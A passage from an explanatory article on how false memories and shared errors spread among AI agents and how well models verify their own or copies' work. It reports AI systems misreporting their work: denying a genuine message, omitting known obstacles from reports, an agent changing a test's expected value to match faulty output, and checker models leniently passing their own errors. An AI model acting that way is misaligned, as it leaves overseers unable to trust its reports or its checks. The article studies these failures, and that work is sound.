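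Claude Opus 4.6 produced the logs, including the time of the message. Sonnet 4.5 replied that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat. Some agents then looked for the message but could not find it, and Opus 4.5 apologised for "amplifying unverified information". Kozobarich writes that by the end of the day the group had lost confidence in its own records.

This is poor evidence that Sonnet 4.5 had a false memory, because the rules of the game gave it a reason to lie. It is better evidence about how the other agents respond to a confident denial. Opus 4.5 had seen the message, and the log confirmed it, yet the denial made Opus 4.5 withdraw a correct report.

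Another false record from the same game survived a human's correction. The agents voted out an agent that Kozobarich calls Claude Code after it had a technical failure. The next day an organiser explained that the failure was real. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and one of them wrote in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". Any later session that read only this note would have no reason to think the failure was real.

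#### The hacking that did not happen

In August 2026, Opus 4.5 came to believe that someone had hacked its account and sent messages in its name. In *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, floomf2653 reconstructs what happened from the Village's time-stamped logs. The trouble began with Opus 4.6, which had borrowed mana, the play money of the prediction market Manifold. It had bet on the tennis player Sinner and had also hallucinated two Grand Slam titles for him. When the loan was nearly due, its money was tied up in bets.

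On the afternoon of 6 August, Opus 4.5 asked three Manifold users for money on Opus 4.6's behalf. Immediately afterwards, someone really did hack Opus 4.6's account and gave away most of its mana. One of the users then asked, through Opus 4.5, that Opus 4.6 send whatever it had to the lender. Opus 4.5 passed this request on to the group chat and to a second user. When Opus 4.6 refused, Opus 4.5 told the other two users but forgot the second one, so its conversation with that user ended with a request to send everything to the lender.

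GLM-5.2, a model from another developer, was responsible for the agents' well-being. The agents kept a numbered list of suspected manipulation attempts, headed "Pattern 14", and GLM-5.2 added a message about the loan as instance 58. It soon announced a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign" against Opus 4.6. About half an hour later, Opus 4.6 changed a line in its memory from ignoring all spam to ignoring all pressure about the loan.

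The next morning Opus 4.5 opened the conversation with the second user. It found a message of its own that it didn't remember writing and that contradicted the story all the agents now had in memory. It concluded that someone had hacked or impersonated it. GLM-5.2 accepted this, and the supposed impersonation became instance 66 of the pattern. Three agents then included it in a draft blog post about the affair.

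As in November, the messages were genuine, but the agent didn't remember them. GLM-5.2 didn't invent the hacking, but its list gave Opus 4.5 an explanation, and the new case then seemed to confirm the list. The agents were understandably suspicious, since someone had broken into Opus 4.6's account the day before. Still, Opus 4.5 and GLM-5.2 could have found where the messages came from by checking the previous day's log, as floomf2653 did.

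The agents' description of other events changed too. Manifold charges 10 mana to send a message, and dozens of users paid this to tell Opus 4.6 to repay the loan. One user sent 5,000 mana for the same purpose. The agents first recorded these payments as part of the pressure campaign, but in the draft post they described them as a spontaneous effort by the community to restore Opus 4.6's balance.

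floomf2653 also argues that GLM-5.2's warnings led Opus 4.6 to go back on its promise to repay. The order of events fits, because Opus 4.6 was looking for ways to repay before the hack and refused outright the next day. But the hack alone might have had this effect. Opus 4.6 also gave another reason, which was that repaying would use up nearly all its mana and conflict with its goal. To separate these causes, someone would have to run the same afternoon again without GLM-5.2's messages.

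### What past errors do to later work

Controlled experiments show that errors in a model's context can also make new errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that gives each common word in it a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

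If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes t steps without an error with probability p^t. The number of steps it can complete with a chance of success s is then:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, a model would have an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9%, 693 steps. In the experiment, nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake, because accuracy per step fell as the task went on.

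A long context alone could explain this, so Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old error did not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

Both explanations were right. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, and it fell further as the researchers put more errors into the history. Very large models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, almost completely overcame the problem of length but not the effect of past errors, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A likely cause is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so they are more likely to produce wrong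 sums after a history full of them.

Only the Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on were unaffected. These models were trained through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step did not keep its accuracy from falling.

Sinha and colleagues read the thinking models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers. The models could ignore those answers because the dictionary and all the words were still in the context, so they could work out the total again. But an agent that reads "sent" in its memory cannot recover the frozen page by reasoning, because the page is no longer in its context.

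Removing old turns from the context also helped the ordinary models. But this works only if the latest state contains everything the next step needs, as a running total does. Most projects also need older information, which is why agents keep a memory.

Sinha and colleagues looked for the same effect in records of agent failures that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. These estimates depend on how they interpreted the annotations, and an agent that repeats a bad search might simply not know a better one.

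### Reasoning models are only partly immune

Thinking models don't escape the effect on harder problems. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems in mathematics, science and programming, sometimes with one or two wrong draft solutions. They told the models to verify each draft before writing a new solution. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 13 problems from AIME 2025, an American school mathematics contest.

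| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

Qwen3-32B belongs to the family that ignored its past errors in the adding task, but here a wrong draft lowered its score by more than 20 percentage points. The difference probably comes from the task. The thinking models could add a list of numbers without using their old totals, whereas Cheng and colleagues asked them to study the draft, and a wrong approach to a contest problem can look convincing.

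The strongest models lost much less, and on some of the other contests GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost nothing. Both models date from 2025, so current models may be even more robust. Cheng and colleagues also kept only problems that the open-weight models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, where a draft can make the most difference.

Telling a model that the draft was wrong and warning it not to copy it did not reliably help. Most of the open-weight models still did much worse than with no draft. In a puzzle whose solutions could be compared step by step, the models' new attempts were closer in structure to the wrong draft than attempts made without it.

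The drafts came from the three open-weight models that did best on each task, so most models were reading another model's mistakes. A wrong draft can therefore do harm whether it was written by the reader, a copy of the reader or a different model. When Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its own solution, its accuracy gradually declined, while the accuracy of a majority vote among its separate attempts improved.

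Other experiments suggest that the content of the error matters as well as the length of the text. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small programming models lost 6.1 percentage points when their own failed program was in the context, but nothing when the context contained a similar amount of code that solved other tasks. The harm was mostly absent in the largest of the three models, which had 7 billion parameters.

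*Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on difficult multiple-choice science questions after a wrong answer had appeared in the conversation. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated that answer, compared with the roughly 33% expected if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer, even a wrong one. An agent's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether its memory is accurate, since reading the memory may have produced that confidence.

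A long context can also do harm by making a model check its work less often. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that reasoning models started fewer self-checks when the context contained a lot of extra material. Telling the models to check everything again recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the same instruction worked better without the extra material. An agent with a long memory may therefore check its work both less often and less well.

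None of these experiments tested memory files directly. They show that errors in a model's context can make its new work worse. In most of the Village's episodes, agents instead believed a particular false claim, and both problems can occur in a long project.

### What has improved since 2025

Newer agents have fewer of the habits that put false entries in the Village's early memories. Tekofsky reports that the agents of late 2025 were more truthful and stayed on task longer than those from the start of the year. GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's tendency to hallucinate resources, and Gemini 3 Pro kept working through setbacks that would have made Gemini 2.5 Pro give up. Opus 4.5 played 15 matches in a chess tournament, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 8. Tekofsky attributes the difference to more reliable and effective actions.

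The comparison is limited because GPT-5.2 had been in the Village for a few weeks at most when Tekofsky wrote, while o3's false memories had built up over months. The organisers had also changed the agents' instructions during the year. Better agents can still get confused as a group. Opus 4.5 took part in the mix-up over the blog comment, the retreat over Sonnet 4.5's message and the imagined hacking. Kozobarich expects better models to make fewer basic mistakes but doubts that this alone will make groups of them work well.

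Models have not become steadily more honest in reporting their work either. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems explained that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps it had taken.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work with many steps, at less than a third of the cost. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". These omissions, such as not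 mentioning a missing file, increased in two tests. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce them.

When a model leaves a known obstacle out of a report, it still knows about the obstacle, so the omission is not a false memory. But the next session, or a copy that takes over the work, has only the report. If the agent in the theatre example had left out the frozen page, its first note would already have read "sent", and even a perfect summary of that note would have repeated the mistake.

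## What happens when a model checks its own copy's work

A common safeguard against misleading reports is to have a second agent check the work before anyone relies on it. When the agents on a project are copies of one model, the checker is usually a copy too. In self-verification, a model judges its own work or a copy's, so a mistake typical of the model, such as the 30-day month, will probably look right to the checker too.

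### The checker's two errors

A checker's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it passes, and its false rejection rate is the share of right answers it rejects. Neither rate alone shows whether checking is worthwhile, because a checker can have a false rejection rate of zero by passing everything, or a false acceptance rate of zero by rejecting everything.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, combine the two rates in a measure called verifier gain. It is the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the share of all answers that are right. Suppose that the solver, meaning the model that produces the answers, is right with probability a, and that the checker passes a share t of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones. Then:

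verifier gain = a × t / (a × t + (1 − a) × f) − a

If a solver is right 70% of the time and a checker passes 95% of right answers, the checker accepts 665 right answers out of 1,000 answers in total. If the solver is a different model, the checker might also pass 40% of the wrong answers, or 120. About 85% of the accepted answers are then right, a gain of 15 points over the solver alone. If the solver is a copy of the checker, the checker might pass 70% of the wrong answers, or 210, and the gain drops to 6 points. The solver and checker both fail on the extra 90 answers, which happens more with copies for the same reason that two copies often fail on the same question.

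A checker's accuracy is a poor substitute for its gain. If a solver is right 95% of the time, a checker that approves every answer is also right 95% of the time, but its gain is zero.

Verifier gain estimates how much accuracy improves when a solver keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer. Lu and colleagues tested this with 144 solver-checker pairs and up to ten attempts per problem. Pairs with a higher predicted gain tended to improve more. But the formula treats attempts as independent, with the same chance of being right each time, which doesn't hold for errors that a model repeats at every attempt. Suppose a solver answers 70% of questions correctly and fails on the same 30% every time. A checker that passes 40% of wrong answers has a 99% chance of passing at least one of ten, so final accuracy stays at about 70%. The rejections would still be a useful warning, but only if somebody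 investigated them instead of asking the solver to try again.

### Copies and other models as checkers

Lu and colleagues studied 37 open-weight models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using nine benchmarks ranging from Sudoku and school mathematics to science and general knowledge. Their main comparison used 21 models from four families: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families. The prompt always presented the answer as a student's work and told the model to reason before giving a verdict.

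On average, models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from checking models in the same family, and most from checking models in other families. Models that were better at the tasks were no better at checking themselves. They accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and a slightly smaller share from other families.

The gains differ partly because a very accurate solver leaves little to improve. The checker that passes 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones gains 20 points on a solver that is right half the time, but 3 points on one that is right 95% of the time. The strongest models in the study therefore had less to gain from checking themselves than from checking the others, most of which were weaker. This can't explain why the strongest models' false acceptance rate rose, although their few remaining errors may be harder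 for any checker to spot.

Some pairs counted as cross-family in the study were closely related, because the DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger model R1. The advantage of an unrelated checker may therefore be larger than the averages suggest.

The results were more consistent when Lu and colleagues measured similarity directly, by comparing embeddings of 12 models' solutions. A checker passed more of a solver's wrong answers when the solver's solutions were more like its own, both within model families and between them. Between families, greater similarity also went with a smaller gain from checking.

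Gains also tended to be larger on Sudoku and mathematics problems. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, because the checker only has to look for repeated numbers. When a question depends on recalling a fact, checking is no easier than answering, because a checker that doesn't know the fact can't recognise a wrong answer. To catch many mistakes in long projects, such as the 30-day month, the reviewer likewise needs the same knowledge as the programmer.

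### Why strong reasoning models gain least from checking themselves

Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the strongest model families in the study, gained almost nothing from self-verification. Lu and colleagues suspected that these models already check their work while solving a problem. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong", and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

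Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes in its first drafts and can notice 60 of them. If it doesn't check as it goes, all 100 end up in its answers, and a copy that checks the answers can find 60. If it does check as it goes, it removes the 60 before answering. A copy that looks for the same things will then find few of the remaining 40, because the model's own checks missed them.

The phrase count is only indirect evidence, because a model can write "wait" without checking anything and the four families differ in many other ways. Lu and colleagues also compared Qwen models before and after the training that taught them to reason, which holds more factors fixed. After this training, the models solved problems much better, especially in the Qwen3 family, but they accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-verification. They also became more useful for checking other families'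 answers. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so Qwen3 is probably a better guide to them than Llama 3, although all the models tested were much weaker than today's.

### General leniency and leniency towards one's own errors

A copy that passes 70% of its own wrong answers may pass other models' wrong answers just as often, so a high false acceptance rate does not by itself show that a copy is a worse checker than another model. The same checker also has to be tested on other models' errors, and the comparison has to account for some models making more convincing errors than others.

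Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, carried out such a comparison with six small open-weight models that answer questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows. When the models checked their own answers, they passed 71% of the wrong ones on average, and about half of all their verdicts were mistaken. Jin and colleagues then collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had all six judge every one, without saying which model had written it. They fitted the 122,364 verdicts with a statistical model that adds up several influences:

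log-odds of passing = the checker's general leniency + how convincing the author's errors are + the dataset + an extra amount if checker and author are the same model

The odds are the share of wrong answers that the checker passes divided by the share it rejects. The last term gives an odds ratio, the factor by which these odds rise when a model judges its own error. All six odds ratios were well above 1. The last column of the table converts them into percentages for a checker that would pass half of comparable errors by other models.

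| Checker | Odds ratio for its own errors | Share of its own errors passed, against 50% for others |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 70% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 76% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 81% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 84% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 90% |

The checker in the worked example passed 40% of another model's errors and 70% of a copy's. Its odds ratio is therefore 3.5, which would place it in the middle of this group.

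The models did not need to recognise their own writing to behave like this. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the question again, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time, which makes this another common-cause error.

The leniency may not be specific to errors. In a further test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the models favoured their own right answers as well as their wrong ones. The preference was 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers on average, but this came from three of the six models. For the other three, the difference was close to zero or went the other way. MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio, favoured its own right and wrong answers about equally.

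False acceptance also did lasting harm when the models used the verdicts to revise their work. After five rounds of answering and checking, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the checker's approval.

Jin and colleagues improved the checks without changing the model. Their method has the model answer the question again without seeing the first answer, and turns any disagreement into a narrow question about the image, such as whether a shadow lies on the left or the right. The model then looks at the image to answer only this question, and the first answer stands only if the observation supports it. This lowered the false acceptance rate to about 40% and stopped the loss of accuracy over five rounds. The checks were still weak, averaging 61% on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

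These figures come from small models and an unusually difficult setting. Reading a scan a second time is about as hard as the first, and in a smaller comparison the models accepted 22 to 34 percentage points more wrong answers on medical images than on ordinary ones. The odds ratios are therefore better evidence that special leniency exists than of how large it is in other settings.

### Bias or a hard question

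A model might also pass more of its own errors because they all come from questions it failed, whereas other models' errors include some on questions it can answer, which are easy for it to reject. *Verification Mirage* uses a statistical model that allows for some questions being harder for particular checkers, but this may not fully correct for this difference.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) examined the same problem in model judges, which choose the better of two answers. Earlier studies had found that judges often choose their own answer even when it is worse. Roytburg and colleagues repeated four of these studies with a control that replaced the judge's own inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the judge chooses the other model's answer just as often, it is not favouring itself.

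By this test, the judges' uncertainty on hard questions accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference on average, and roughly half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. In a reading test, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave 33.5% of its vote to its own inferior answers but about 41% to other models' inferior answers, so the 33.5% is not evidence of favouritism. Gemma 2 9B, however, still favoured its own inferior answers by 23 percentage points on a set of general requests.

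Self-preference is far from universal. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 judges and found that eight favoured their own text, nine disfavoured it (Claude Sonnet 4.5 most strongly) and three showed almost no preference. The preference is clearest when a model rates the general quality of a text. It was weak or absent in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), where four models had to accept or reject corrections that software could verify. The position of the work in the conversation can also matter. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rated the same work more favourably when it appeared in their own earlier turn than in a new context. Telling them that they had written it had little effect.

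A copy checking another copy's work may accept an error because it is biased or because it can't answer the question itself. The cause makes little difference to the false acceptance rate in a group of copies, because they find the same questions hard, but it makes a large difference to the remedy. Hiding the author's name can only help against bias, and the models in *Verification Mirage* accepted their own errors without knowing whose they were. A different model can help with a hard question if it knows the answer.

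### Judges that favour similar models

The leniency extends to models that are merely similar to the checker. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions without an answer key. They also gave the questions to all the models in multiple-choice form, and used these results to measure how similar each judge was to each model:

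similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree by chance. A similarity of 0 means the two models agree no more often than this, and 1 means they always agree.

Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. In the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 51%, so the judge had ranked them in the wrong order.

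More accurate models tend to be more similar to a good judge, so a correlation between similarity and the judge's scores could arise without any bias. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for all nine judges. The judges marked the answers from their own knowledge, so a judge could accept a wrong answer because it would make the same mistake, even if it had no preference for a familiar style.

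A model from the same family is therefore likely to have some of a copy's weaknesses as a checker, and an unrelated model can have them too. Goel and colleagues also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, and Kim and colleagues found much the same pattern in the wrong options that models choose on multiple-choice questions. This may reduce the advantage of choosing a checker from another developer, though that checker would probably still be no worse than a copy.

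### Marking olympiad proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on larger models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions, most of which required a proof. Human experts spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. They judged 58% of the steps correct, counting any step that relied on an earlier mistake as wrong. The same three models then marked every step. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula for verifier gain to their marks.

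| Checker | Right steps passed | Wrong steps passed | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% | 28 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% | 27 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 56% | 13 points |

These figures combine steps from solutions by all three models. When Pandit and colleagues separated them by model, the results for self-verification were mixed. Gemini accepted 93% of its own correct steps but only 85% of GPT-5's. It also caught fewer wrong steps in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions, which looks like leniency towards itself. But Gemini's solutions were also where GPT-5 caught the fewest wrong steps, so Gemini's mistakes may just have been hard to spot. All three models, including Claude Sonnet 4 itself, caught Sonnet 4's mistakes most easily.

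With three authors and three checkers, it is hard to separate a model's leniency towards its own work from differences in how easy the mistakes are to spot. The results do show that a copy is not always the worst available checker. GPT-5 found mistakes better than Sonnet 4, so replacing a GPT-5 reviewer with Sonnet 4 for variety would probably have let more errors through.

Pandit and colleagues also conclude that checking a proof is easier than writing one. For nearly every problem, a model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right as the author. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a checker that passes every step in a proof where 58% are right will judge 58% of them correctly. A higher score shows only that the checker rejected more wrong steps than right ones.

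The study found that giving gpt-oss-20B, a small open-weight model, more time to reason in a single reading improved the marking considerably, while taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick readings by copies of the model barely improved it.

### Agents that test their own work

An agent that writes a program can also run it, which gives it information it did not have when it wrote the code. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents on command-line tasks. The researchers used language models to find the point in each record where the agent first had a complete solution. They then recreated that state on a fresh system and ran the official test, so they knew whether the solution was right when the agent began checking it.

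The agents checked their solutions in over 99% of cases. They passed 90% of the right solutions and detected 61% of the wrong ones. When a check reported an error, it was almost always right, but only 52% of the solutions that passed were right. These averages imply that only about 30% of the first solutions were right, so even a fairly good checker would have let through many wrong ones.

Checking still helped. Accuracy rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one, even though the agents repaired only half of the errors they detected. This gain is much larger than those Lu and colleagues found for strong reasoning models, probably because running a program can reveal errors that rereading it would not. Luo and colleagues did not have other models check the same solutions, so their results don't show whether a different model would have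 done better.

A test that an agent writes for its own work can repeat the mistake it is supposed to catch. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter when writing a simulation of how a material hardens under load. The model used the same misinterpretation to calculate the test's expected result, so the program's incorrect output matched it. In another task, the agent replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that agreed with its faulty output.

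A copy can still add something despite both problems. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that a checker with the same weights can have different information and a narrower task. But if the copy writes tests based on the same misreading as the original, passing them is no better evidence than the copy's opinion.

### One Claude agent supervising another

In Anthropic's Project Vend, a Claude agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's office, first on Claude Sonnet 4 and later on Sonnet 4.5. In the first phase, it lost money by giving employees discounts and free items whenever they pressed for them. According to *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic therefore added a chief executive in the second phase, an agent called Seymour Cash that ran the same model. Cash set sales targets, and its approval was required for financial decisions.

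After Cash started, discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full price of a sale, while a discount costs only part of it. The shop began to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of Cash.

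Anthropic writes that Cash "shared many of the deficiencies and blind spots of Claudius", which it finds unsurprising because both ran the same model. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because no other model ever did the job. Anthropic also suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the models to be helpful. Other developers do this too, so their models might have had the same problems. Cash approved eight in nine requests, but this does not establish a false acceptance rate, because the report doesn't give the number of requests Cash should have refused.

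In one case, both agents missed that a proposed contract was illegal. An employee suggested agreeing to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash praised the idea and drew up terms for 400 pounds, and the other agent did not object. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan.

A fixed procedure helped the shop more than the supervisor did. Anthropic instructed Claudius to look up prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

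## What fresh contexts, larger panels and different models add

Copies of a model can share errors through their weights, the conversations they have read, or their instructions and files. A fresh context is a new session in which the checker sees the work but not the conversation that produced it, which removes any errors that came from that conversation. Adding reviewers that run the same model averages out chance differences between readings. A reviewer running a different model has different weights, although its training probably overlaps with the first model's. None of these measures corrects a faulty input, such as the theatre's old seating plan.

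### What a fresh context removes

The theatre's agents divided prices by 100 because of a chat message. A copy that sees the code and the database but not the chat has no reason to think that prices are in pence, and it may well ask why they are being divided. A fresh context does little to catch the 30-day month mistake, because that mistake comes from the model's habits.

Telling a model to disregard something works much less well than removing it. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and dataset after someone had pressed a false claim on the model in conversation. Asking the model to start afresh restored its normal answers in only 2 of the 14, and a retraction by the user did no better. Asking it to check the fact worked in 3. Deleting the conversation worked in all 14, and replacing it with a neutral summary worked in 11.

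The reviewer still sees the work itself, however, and the work may be wrong. Cheng and colleagues found that models did worse after reading a wrong draft, and they looked separately at the attempts in which a model had correctly labeled the draft wrong. In those attempts, Nvidia's Nemotron models partly recovered, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than it did with no draft. A reviewer that has to repair the work as well as judge it may therefore be misled by an error it has already detected.

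Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, measured how much a fresh context helps a model review its own work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and then planted five errors in each. Song scored the reviews by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of planted errors found and the share of reported problems that were planted errors. Reviews in a fresh session averaged 28.6% and reviews in the original session 27.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly less than a fresh one. But for this second review the model had instructions to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before, which would lower the score in any session.

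The fresh context did not seem to change which errors Claude found, either. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) went back to the same reviews and calculated the overlap between pairs of them, which is the number of errors both reviews found divided by the number found by at least one. Two fresh reviews overlapped by 52% on average. A fresh review and one from the original session were no less alike, with an overlap of 60%.

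The experiment probably understates how much a fresh context can help. Claude had planted the errors on instruction, in separate sessions, so the original conversation contained no arguments for them that a fresh context could remove. When an agent has spent an hour defending a wrong design, its context does contain such arguments.

### Checking ten attempts with one model

*VeriHarness*, a paper from October 2026 by researchers at Cambridge and Google, describes a fuller procedure in which one model does the work and all the checking. The model first attempts each task ten times in separate runs. The tasks come from five benchmarks of long office and programming work, such as writing a legal memo or completing a financial spreadsheet.

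The researchers first compared ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at each of 434 tasks in banking, law and consulting. All ten attempts agreed on 917 points and were wrong on 34% of them, including points that all ten left out. The attempts disagreed on another 775 points. At least one attempt was right on 74% of these, but the most common answer was right on only 47%. Voting would therefore discard many correct answers and leave the shared errors uncorrected, so the procedure treats the two kinds of point differently.

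In the paper's example, the task is to report a company's revenue for 2025. Two attempts use the figure of 100 million from a draft report, a third uses 120 million from the final report, and all three give the amount in dollars.

1. One copy of the model, the resolver, looks for points on which the attempts differ and checks them against the source files. It finds that the final report replaced the draft, so 120 million is right.
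2. Another copy, the challenger, works in a separate context and looks for errors in what the attempts share. It checks the currency and finds that the amount is in euros.
3. A third session with a fresh context reads the evidence that both have recorded, but not their conversations. It picks the best attempt and decides which corrections the evidence supports.
4. The same session then makes the corrections and lists whatever remains unsettled.

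The table gives average scores over the five benchmarks. The last row gives the score from always picking the best of the ten attempts, which requires already knowing the grades.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote among ten | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| A checker with access to the files but no procedure | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| The procedure, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
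| The procedure, with corrections | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best attempt, chosen by grade | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Voting added less than a point for either model, while the full procedure added more than six. The researchers spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $40 for each set of ten, and checking them cost extra.

The paper gives four reasons why a model with fixed weights can catch its own errors. Several attempts expose alternatives that no single attempt considered. A checker can give all its attention to one claim, while the agent that wrote it had to do the whole task. The checker can also search the files for evidence about that claim, and it can use written instructions, which the researchers call skills, about how such work tends to go wrong.

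Separate contexts seem to matter less than the other components. When the researchers put the resolver and the challenger into one context, Opus 4.8 lost 0.8 points. It lost 2.3 without the written instructions, 1.8 without the challenger and 3.5 without the resolver. But every version left the final decision to a fresh context, so the experiment doesn't show how much using a fresh context for that decision contributed.

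Errors common to all ten attempts were the hardest to remove. The challenger never rejected a correct shared claim, but it let many wrong ones stand. In about 70% of these cases, it had checked an intermediate result that was correct, while the error came in a later step. On tasks where all ten attempts gave the same answer, choosing among them gained only 0.6 points over the average attempt, compared with 6.1 points where the answers differed. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because when all ten answers are the same, only the correction step can replace a wrong one.

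In a further experiment, the model rewrote its own checking instructions after seeing how graders had marked its failures. In two runs on different benchmarks, it added a rule not to count a recalculation as confirmation just because it matches the other attempts. That is good advice for any group of copies, but the model learned it from graders who had the right answers, and copies working on an ordinary project get no such feedback.

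### More reviewers from the same model

Asking the same model for another review is the simplest way to enlarge a check, but it may add little. In Song's first run, one fresh review by Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors, and a second found only eight more.

*When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) tested adding another answer from the same model when the vote among that model's answers to a mathematics problem was close. Accuracy on these problems changed by 0.0 percentage points, but there were only 59 close votes, so a gain or loss of up to about nine points remains possible.

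In many review panels, the reviewers read one another's comments and then score the work again. This lets them share good objections, but it also lets them sway one another's judgments. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied this process over five rounds in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*. In their programming experiment, one agent wrote code, four reviewers scored its readiness for use from 1 to 5, and the first agent then revised the code in response to their comments. One reviewer concentrated on security, one on correctness, one on efficiency and one on readability. All five agents were copies of one model, and the researchers ran the experiment with each of nine models.

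The researchers track three tendencies. Let m(t) be the reviewers' average score in round t.

conformity: the variance of the scores is smaller in round t + 1 than in round t

polarisation: m(t + 1) is closer to one end of the scale than m(t) was

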